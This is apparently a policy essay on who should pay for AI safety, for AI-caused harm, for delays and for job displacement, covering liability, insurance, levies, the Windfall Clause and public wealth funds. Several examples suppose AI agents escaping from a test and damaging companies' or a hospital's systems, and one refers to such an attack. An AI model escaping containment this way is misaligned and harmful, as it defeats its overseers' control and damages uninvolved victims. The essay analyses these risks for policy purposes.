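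## Who should pay for prevention and for harm?

The transition creates three kinds of burden: funding safety research and oversight, losing money or opportunities when development slows, and suffering the damage when AI causes harm. The table shows who bears each burden now and who would bear it under the main proposals.

| Cost | Who bears it now | Who would bear it under the main proposals |
|---|---|---|
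| Safety and oversight work | Developers for their own research; taxpayers and donors for outside testing | Developers through fees or levies; taxpayers for the rest |
| Delay | The company that slows down, its customers, and people waiting for the benefits | All frontier developers together, with their customers and the same people waiting |
| Damage | Victims first; developers if a court holds them liable | Developers whether or not they were careless; then insurers, then the state |

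### The cheapest way to avoid harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the standard economic answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the sum of the damage from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. The law can do this by charging the damage to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take the precautions that cost less than the damage they prevent, and skip the ones that cost more.

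Suppose AI agents that escape from a test would do $50 million of damage. The developer could contain them for $10 million. The thousand companies they might attack could each keep them out for $1 million, or $1 billion in total. The developer will spend the $10 million if it has to pay for the damage. But if the companies have to pay for it, none of them will spend $1 million to prevent an average loss of $50,000.

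The answer may change if a criminal attacks the same companies with a downloaded open-weight model. The developer can no longer contain the model, and the cheapest precaution may be a single patch from a software supplier that all thousand companies use. Before release, the cheapest precaution might have been for the developer to keep the model private.

When a technology is new, a court may not know which precaution would have been cheapest. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that courts should ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the comparison. For a frontier model, that is usually the developer, which sees the test results first and decides when to release the model.

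### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes test this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented on average. Under this test, a company was negligent if it skipped a $10 million precaution that would have removed a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage, because the expected loss was $50 million.

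Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law already classes such activities as "abnormally dangerous", and Weil wants it to treat frontier AI in much the same way.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack. Under negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI should have acted differently, for example by stopping the evaluation after the alert on 27 June. Proving this would depend on OpenAI's internal records. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents caused the damage.

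Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. It also makes the developer consider whether to train a model at all, since even careful training carries some risk. But possible victims may become careless if someone else always pays. Courts can reduce that carelessness by awarding less to a company that ignored a known flaw in its own software.

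### When the damage is larger than the company

Neither rule works properly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would save society $7 billion on average, but the firm would lose money by paying for it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because there would be no courts and nobody to sue.

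Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind. He proposes imposing the missing liability earlier. Courts would award punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, after smaller accidents that show a company was also risking a catastrophe.

In the example, the firm does not bear $9 billion of the expected harm. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller, related accident, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and damaging a hospital's records. If the firm had to pay $90 billion in punitive damages for that accident, its expected costs would rise by $9 billion, to the full $10 billion. It would then pay for the $3 billion precaution if the precaution also prevented the smaller accident.

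Companies might respond by preventing only the smaller accidents. For example, a $1 billion filter that halved the chance of the hospital accident would save the firm $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages, even if it did nothing about the catastrophe. Weil, replying to this objection online, accepted that companies could have strong incentives to get rid of "warning shots" without making a disaster much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If the filter was the most cost-effective way to prevent the hospital accident, the firm would owe the hospital compensation but no punitive damages.

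### Could courts award such sums?

American courts would be very unlikely to award $90 billion on these grounds today. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the hospital's losses were $100 million, that would usually keep punitive damages below $1 billion. The Court has also said judges may consider the harm that was likely to result, which might help Weil's case, but it has never approved anything close to $90 billion.

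Lawsuits over major accidents can last so long that an AI company could train dozens of models before they end. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. Exxon appealed until 2008, 19 years after the spill, when the Supreme Court reduced the award to about $500 million.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The table shows how much the punitive damages in the example depend on that estimate.

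| Estimated risk of the catastrophe | Smaller accident has a 1-in-10 chance | Smaller accident has a 1-in-100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $90 billion | $900 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $900 billion | $9 trillion |

Experts disagree about AI risk by more than this, so each side could find a respected expert to testify for the row it prefers. The last amount is nine times what the firm is worth. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, Weil's remedy stops working once the chance of a smaller accident falls below about 0.9%, because the firm couldn't pay the damages.

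Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies that liability deals directly with the core problem. Officials don't need to know which precautions work, because a company that has to pay for the harm will look for them itself.

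This is a good argument for strict liability when a company can afford the damage. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, since a court would need much the same estimate of risk as a regulator, and would make it only after an accident. Damages also won't deter a company that is sure its model is safe, because it never expects to pay them. Liability could still make both firms in the race more careful by increasing their losses in a disaster, but only if they had to answer to the same courts.

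### What insurers will cover

A law could require developers to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers. Victims would then have someone to claim from, and insurers would have their own reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Weil now includes this in his plan. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), he proposed requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

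AI developers can't currently buy enough insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million against errors by AI models. Insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers may be accumulating liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

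Insurers normally rely on accidents happening independently, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few who have a loss. But a faulty AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

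Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Ordinary businesses that use AI may also lose insurance coverage. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that don't mention AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far. But insurers have begun to add exclusions. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes a standard form, available since January 2026, that excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

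By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it later, but few insurers have used theirs yet. Special AI policies don't always fill the gap. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out almost every large language model.

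Insurers can still improve safety. They often test an AI system in simulations before they insure it, which amounts to an independent audit. David Sacks suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability if their staff had reported a safety problem under the White House accord. That would give executives a reason to fix such problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

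Compulsory insurance at today's coverage limits would do little to reduce the largest risks, because an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $50 million accident.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and electricity companies didn't want to risk bankruptcy. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

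The current system has three layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of commercial insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's 90 or so large reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each one, in yearly instalments.
3. If damage exceeds these two layers, about $16 billion in total, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the victims.

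In return, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a valve was at fault. Because operators share the second layer, each has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that AI developers have limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and that they be required to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. When several companies judge whether a model is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first, but an insurer with its own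 money at stake might refuse to cover that company.

The nuclear pool has never had to make a large payment. Claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident came to about $70 million, which commercial insurance covered. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation alone for the Fukushima accident at ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, or more than four times today's American cap. Japan doesn't limit its operators' liability, but the plant's owner couldn't pay, and the state had to lend it the money.

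An AI pool would also have far fewer members. If five frontier developers each promised $20 billion, the pool would total $100 billion, or 1% of the damage in the earlier example. A disaster might also make investors abandon all five companies just when they had to pay.

The companies' owners gain most from a cap on liability. If it were set at $100 billion, the trillion-dollar firm's share of the expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and victims and taxpayers would bear the other $900 million. Customers might pay slightly lower prices, and chipmakers and cloud companies would gain if exclusive liability meant nobody could sue them. Victims of moderate accidents would get their money sooner and with less argument, but victims of a very large one would depend on Congress.

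*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. But Congress capped nuclear liability because the industry struggled to attract investors, whereas Anthropic's record share sale succeeded without a cap. Some industry officials already want the government to guarantee AI liabilities. If it does, it should charge developers for the guarantee and cap their liability close to what they could pay, because a free guarantee with a low cap would subsidise the most dangerous models.

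### What companies and governments spend on safety

No frontier developer publishes a full account of its safety spending. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose the amount in its draft prospectus but told investors that the returns on such spending were unclear. The best available figures measure computing power and staff.

Anthropic calculated from its own records for one week in July 2026 that 6% of its research computing went to safety. Safety's share was 12% of the computing used for research carried out by AI itself, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls both figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also says computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more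 on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the 6% share held all quarter, safety research used less than $600 million of this, because part of the total went to serving customers. This rough upper limit excludes salaries.

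The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 people who worked full-time on safety, about 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but wouldn't provide better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

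Larger promises have proved hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the safety of superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team in charge of that work less than a year later. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is over five times the share of computing power that Anthropic reported devoting to safety.

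Governments spend much less on testing. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These figures are budgets rather than audited spending, and they exclude secret work by intelligence agencies. Still, the British institute's annual budget was less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day of the third quarter of 2026. In Jones's model, when any spending on AI safety is justified, the best amount is usually whole percentage points of GDP.

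### Levies or general taxation

A levy makes developers pay for risks they create. Governments could charge it on AI chips, on computing used for training or on a company's revenue. A 1% charge on Anthropic's computing bill, at that quarter's rate, would raise about $400 million a year. That alone could almost pay for the thousand public specialists that Winter and Bullock's plan would leave taxpayers to fund.

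General taxation has advantages too. Safety research is a public good that benefits everyone who might die in a disaster, and taxpayers already fund armies and disease control for the same reason. Developers would also pass part of a levy on to their customers, including schools and hospitals that don't train models themselves.

A levy on computing power doesn't reward developers for being careful, because one with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same number of chips. The levy would work better alongside liability or risk-based insurance premiums, which are lower for safer companies.

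An agency funded by a levy could also become reluctant to stop the companies that pay it. If a 90-day halt in training cost the regulator a quarter of its income, the director would have an improper reason to approve the next model. Fixed annual fees would prevent this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it can spend.

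It makes sense for developers to pay for inspections of their own models, since those costs exist only because they build the models. Taxpayers should pay for intelligence on foreign projects and for emergency planning, which a country would need even if it had no frontier developers. Both could fund research that helps every developer.

### Who pays for a delay?

One way to slow AI development is to move computing power from making models more capable to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative slowdown in which the share used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% is used to serve customers. People could keep using existing models, and the main drawback for them would be a longer wait for better ones.

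In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, a company begins with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms the top human experts. After that, it no longer needs capability research and may be able to use that computing power to serve customers.

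Taking computing power from customers worsens their service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research preserves customers' present service but delays both better models and the extra computing power they would receive at the end. Gan calculates that taking it from customers causes the smaller loss if they would eventually receive more than 63.5% of the total. They would receive 95% if the company could switch all its research computers to serving them, so the computing power should come from customers. If the company could switch none, they would stay at 45%, and some should come from capability research as well.

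The answer also depends on how much computing power goes to research, because a company that devotes most of its computing power to research loses less time from a cut. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. At that share, capability research is the cheaper source in both cases.

In Gan's main scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the company does the extra safety work early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. These results depend on assumed risks and an assumed benefit from safety research, so they are more useful for comparing who should pay than for predicting what a delay would achieve.

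AI companies must keep paying some costs during a delay. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over the coming decade, about 80% of which the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers can leave easily. If Anthropic slowed down alone, those customers might move to a competitor with a newer model, and Anthropic would lose their revenue while still owing money for the computing capacity.

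A developer that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage, which is one reason for developers to prefer a rule that binds all of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus that Anthropic filed publicly in October to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A common limit would still leave developers with the cost of unused capacity, but their competitors would no longer gain from it. Shareholders have a weak claim to compensation for such a rule, because they chose to invest in a company whose prospectus disclosed that the technology might be catastrophically dangerous.

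People waiting for a cure have a much stronger claim. They did not choose the risk, and they could die because of a delay. But nobody could identify which patients would have survived with faster AI, so a government couldn't compensate them individually the way it might compensate accident victims.

A government that limits frontier training could reduce the losses to patients waiting for new treatments. It could exempt specialised medical systems, which pose little risk of takeover, and researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs. Clinical trials are often the slowest part of developing a treatment, so part of a levy on AI developers could pay for more and faster trials.

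The harm from waiting also depends on age and health. A healthy 20-year-old stands to gain decades of life from a lower risk of extinction and can probably wait two years for better medicine. A 75-year-old with cancer may gain little from the delay and may die before better medicine arrives. Funding trials and treatment through general taxation would let people who benefit from a slower transition bear some of its cost.

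## Who should bear the cost of lost work, and who should share the gains?

A worker who loses a job to AI usually has nobody to sue, because the developer and the employer may both have acted lawfully and carefully. Any compensation has to come from a public programme or a company's promise. How soon people will need it depends partly on how much work AI has already replaced.

### The evidence on jobs

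The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at firms that use its services. They found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. Employment in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

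Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

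Other economists have different explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard thinks remote work is a likelier cause, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America, a research group, notes that recent graduates' prospects had been worsening for years, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. In September 2026 Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

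Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Steady graduate unemployment doesn't rule out an effect, since a graduate who takes a job in a café or goes back to university isn't counted as unemployed. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has established how large a part.

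This evidence supports helping young people into first jobs and preparing for larger losses, but it is too weak to justify paying everyone an income now. American unemployment insurance generally depends on past earnings, so it does little for people who have never been hired, and AI seems to be affecting them first.

### Who owes what

When a bank uses Claude instead of hiring junior analysts, the bank profits as well as Claude's developer, and the bank's customers may pay lower fees. The usual argument for making AI companies pay, that they profit from replacing workers, therefore applies to the bank too. People have always lost jobs to competition, and the law rarely requires the winner to compensate them. A developer's profit is a better reason to tax the developer than to make it pay damages for each lost job, which would require someone to establish which jobs AI had replaced.

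Governments have a duty to give money to people who lose their work, because governments insure citizens against misfortunes that people can't insure against on their own. No private insurer sells a young translator a policy against the disappearance of translation as a career. This argument leaves open whom the state should tax to pay for that support.

Another argument gives everyone a claim to the gains, including people who never lose a job, because AI is built on shared human knowledge. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that generative AI draws economic value from training data that took centuries of human effort to produce. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) points out that the public also subsidises AI by funding basic research and educating engineers. These are good reasons to share the gains, but they don't determine how much to share. Pharmaceutical companies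 also depend on public research and inherited knowledge, and most countries let them keep their profits after tax.

One reply to all three arguments is that ordinary taxation already shares the gains. Developers pay tax on profits, their employees pay income tax, and investors pay when they sell shares. Anthropic objects that governments tax labour much more heavily than capital, so they will collect a shrinking share of the economy if income shifts from workers to owners.

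Suppose a country earns 60 from wages and 40 from capital, and its government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. The government collects 24. If AI raises total income to 150 but wages fall to 45, it collects about 29. Revenue has grown by a fifth while the economy has grown by half, and more people need support. The government could collect 24% of total income again by raising the tax on capital income to about 21%. Ordinary taxation can therefore share the gains within a country if legislators change the rates and the owners of capital don't move their income abroad.

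### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is an AI company's promise to give away part of any extreme profits it later makes. O'Keefe and colleagues measure those profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice. The company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% of the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

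The table applies the schedule to a firm that earns 3% of gross world product, assuming a round figure of $120 trillion for the world's output.

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Amount in the slice | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 3% | $2,400 billion | 20% | $480 billion |
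| Total | $3,600 billion | 13.6% on average | $490.8 billion |

The firm would give away about $491 billion a year, or $60 for every person on Earth. If all of the same profits were taxable in the United States, it would owe $756 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate.

The amount also depends on how many firms share the market. If four companies each earned 0.75% of gross world product, their combined profits would still be $3.6 trillion, but together they would owe only about $31 billion, because none would reach the 20% slice. If they competed hard on price, most of the gains would go to their customers and they might owe nothing. The clause protects people much better against a single dominant company than against unemployment, because a developer could replace millions of workers while earning $100 billion a year and still owe nothing.

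### Could anyone hold the firm to its promise?

Companies might sign because the promise costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015.

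The low cost also matters legally, because directors have to act in their company's interest. American courts usually let them make reasonable donations, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect judges to assess the promise by its cost when it was signed. A company that already expects the windfall would find the clause much more expensive and harder to justify to shareholders, so it has to sign early.

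Other countries' courts may be less helpful. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that the clause could be difficult to enforce in the United Kingdom because the law there differs from Delaware law, which governs many large American companies. Greenman asks how courts would handle a subtle breach that happens before anyone has suffered an obvious loss.

A company might, for example, sell its most promising AI to a firm that hasn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that selling it at full value would produce profits that the clause covers, while selling it for less would hurt the seller's shareholders. The second point assumes that those shareholders don't also own the buyer. If they did, a low price would move the windfall to a company that owed nothing under the clause, and they would keep more of it.

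Signing could also make it harder to raise money, since investors would prefer an otherwise identical company that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. Paying in shares makes little difference, because a company can buy back its shares or sell new ones to raise cash. Exempting new investors would attract them, but if a start-up kept issuing exempt shares, the clause could eventually cover almost nothing. A law that bound every developer would avoid this problem.

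The firm's power may be the hardest obstacle. Profits of $3.6 trillion would equal about two-thirds of annual US federal revenue, and the firm would also own the world's most valuable AI. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might find loopholes or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose that the organisation distributing the money should hold a stake in the firm, have its lawyers paid by the firm, and have access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would help only if the firm still had to obey the courts.

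OpenAI's history shows that a company can change a promise to share its future gains. When it began taking outside investment, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit in its 2025 restructuring, long before the limit would have cost investors anything. The non-profit instead received a stake of about 26%, which may prove valuable.

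A very powerful company could resist taxes too, but a government can start collecting them before the company becomes that powerful, and the company can't later take back what it has paid. The clause's main advantages are that it needs no political majority and that its money can be spent in other countries.

### Taxes on AI and on capital

Governments could tax AI use by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, or tax computing power by the chip or the hour of use. Either tax would apply equally to a company that replaces its staff with AI and a hospital that uses AI to find tumours earlier.

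A fixed charge per token would also go out of date quickly. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of $1 is a 10% tax. If the price fell to $1, as it would in about a year at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the same charge would double what customers paid. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer would still pay nothing.

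In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect transformative AI to erode the two main things governments tax now, people's earnings and their spending. They divide this change into two stages and systematically analyze what governments should tax instead.

In the first stage, AI displaces workers, but people still account for most consumption. Governments could then rely mainly on consumption taxes, with different rates for different goods. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that produces other things. A tax on an entertainment app makes entertainment more expensive, while a tax on AI that designs solar panels raises the price of electricity and slows future growth.

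The drawback of a consumption tax is that it takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend a larger share of it than rich people do. A displaced worker who spends an entire $20,000 benefit on goods taxed at 20% pays one-sixth of it back in tax. An owner who reinvests $20 million in data centres pays no consumption tax on it until someone spends the proceeds. The tax would therefore need to come with cash payments large enough to leave poorer people better off.

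A government can also tax capital without discouraging much investment. Korinek and Lockwood would not tax the normal return, which is roughly what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, according to *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a machine-written summary of their paper. They would tax rents, the extra income that comes from owning something nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. Taxing land heavily doesn't reduce the amount of land. But it is hard to work out how much of an AI company's profit is rent and how much is a reward for taking a risk.

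In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing share of the resources, so taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI systems hold resources worth 100 that grow by 20% a year. A yearly tax of 20% of the stock would bring in 20 every year and stop growth. A 5% tax would bring in only 5 at first, but about 20 a year after a decade, and more after that. The best rate depends on how patient people are. They also assume that people could still collect taxes from AI systems that controlled most of the economy.

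The companies' proposals are less definite. For the most severe scenario, Anthropic lists as possibilities a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, and levies on tokens, computing power or revenue, but it says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax to fund long-term income support. OpenAI also calls for higher capital gains taxes, according to Tech Policy Press. Owners usually owe that tax only when they sell, so a founder who keeps shares and borrows against them can put off paying it for decades.

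### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets for all citizens. Such a fund is the main proposal in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the money to start the fund would come from.

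Futurism objects that the fund would tie public welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. That would be a serious problem if the fund replaced unemployment insurance. But AI shares could usefully supplement that insurance, because they should gain most if AI profitably replaces a lot of labour, which is when workers would most need another source of income. The fund would fail to protect workers if competition or a crash wiped out the profits after the jobs had gone.

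The size of the fund matters more than its design. Altman has suggested that every leading AI company give a 5% stake to such a fund, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which calls the idea either hype or far too little to cover the damage. At Anthropic's listing price, a 5% stake was worth about $75 billion, or $220 for each American. An annual payout of 4% would give each person about $9. Alaska's oil fund is only slightly larger, but the state has fewer than 750,000 residents, and the fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Stakes in five companies worth as much as Anthropic could pay each American about $45 a year, so replacing lost wages would require far larger stakes or far more valuable companies.

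Anthropic prefers individual investment accounts, which the US government has begun to open for newborns. The company wants to extend them to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, partly fund them with shares in AI companies, and let people withdraw money for retraining or moving. The accounts would do little for today's graduates, because at 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,145 in two. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants to combine the accounts with income support.

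### Cash and computing power

Of these instruments, only income support directly replaces lost wages. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) links this support to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, basic payments for people who have used it up or can't find a first job, rules to slow displacement |
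| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, possibly a universal basic income and public wealth funds |

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker's annual pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000, a policy that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that it gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit spending and higher tax revenue, but Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

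Support linked to the unemployment rate grows automatically as more people lose work. But payments for people who can't find a first job would begin only at about 10% unemployment, even though the ADP data show that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has already fallen while total employment has grown. A separate trigger for 22- to 25-year-olds would get help to them sooner.

Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but names no amount. It has committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). By comparison, a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP and more than six times what the firm in the Windfall Clause example would owe the world.

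Altman puts more emphasis on computing power. In his principles, he argues that giving everyone easy-to-use AI with a lot of computing power would let people create value for themselves, while governments "may need to consider new economic models". A computing grant could help someone start a business, and it would matter a great deal if AI became too expensive for ordinary people, but tenants couldn't pay rent with it. If people could sell the grant, it would become a cash payment whose value depended on the price of computing. If they couldn't, much of the benefit would go to people who already had skills and capital, and the AI companies would keep them as customers.

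### Countries without a frontier developer

More than 1.5 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI model from California, the Philippines loses wages, export income and tax revenue. The developer, its shareholders and the insurer are all in the United States, and any tax they pay goes to governments there.

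O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may also give poor countries less opportunity to become richer by using their cheap labour to industrialise, as several Asian countries did. But poor countries would gain from cheaper medical advice, teaching and software.

Losing a customer to a cheaper competitor doesn't normally entitle a country to compensation, and the Philippines won much of this work by being cheaper than American call centres. Filipinos have a stronger claim to a share of the gains because the models learned from text that people all over the world wrote, and because everyone faces the risk of a catastrophe without having a vote on it. Both arguments support giving every person some share, whether or not AI took their job. The table shows how far the main instruments would achieve that.

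| Instrument | What a country without a developer would receive |
|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A share, if the money goes to people worldwide |
| Tax on AI services sold to residents | Revenue from its own customers |
| Tax on chips or data centres | Revenue only from those on its territory |
| Tax on developers' profits or capital gains | Very little without a treaty or foreign aid |
| Another country's public wealth fund | Nothing |
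| Its own public wealth fund | Returns on the shares it can afford |

Only the Windfall Clause was designed to send money across borders. If the $491 billion in the example went to the poorest billion people instead of everyone, each would receive about $490 a year, a large sum for someone living on $2 a day. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money by country, by population or by need. Bostrom's worldwide shareholding would also reach poor countries, but it would mainly benefit people there who have savings to invest.

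The companies' own proposals don't set out a way to send American tax revenue to workers abroad. Anthropic's framework covers the United States, though it says its principles are global. OpenAI's paper also concentrates on the United States but acknowledges that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reports.

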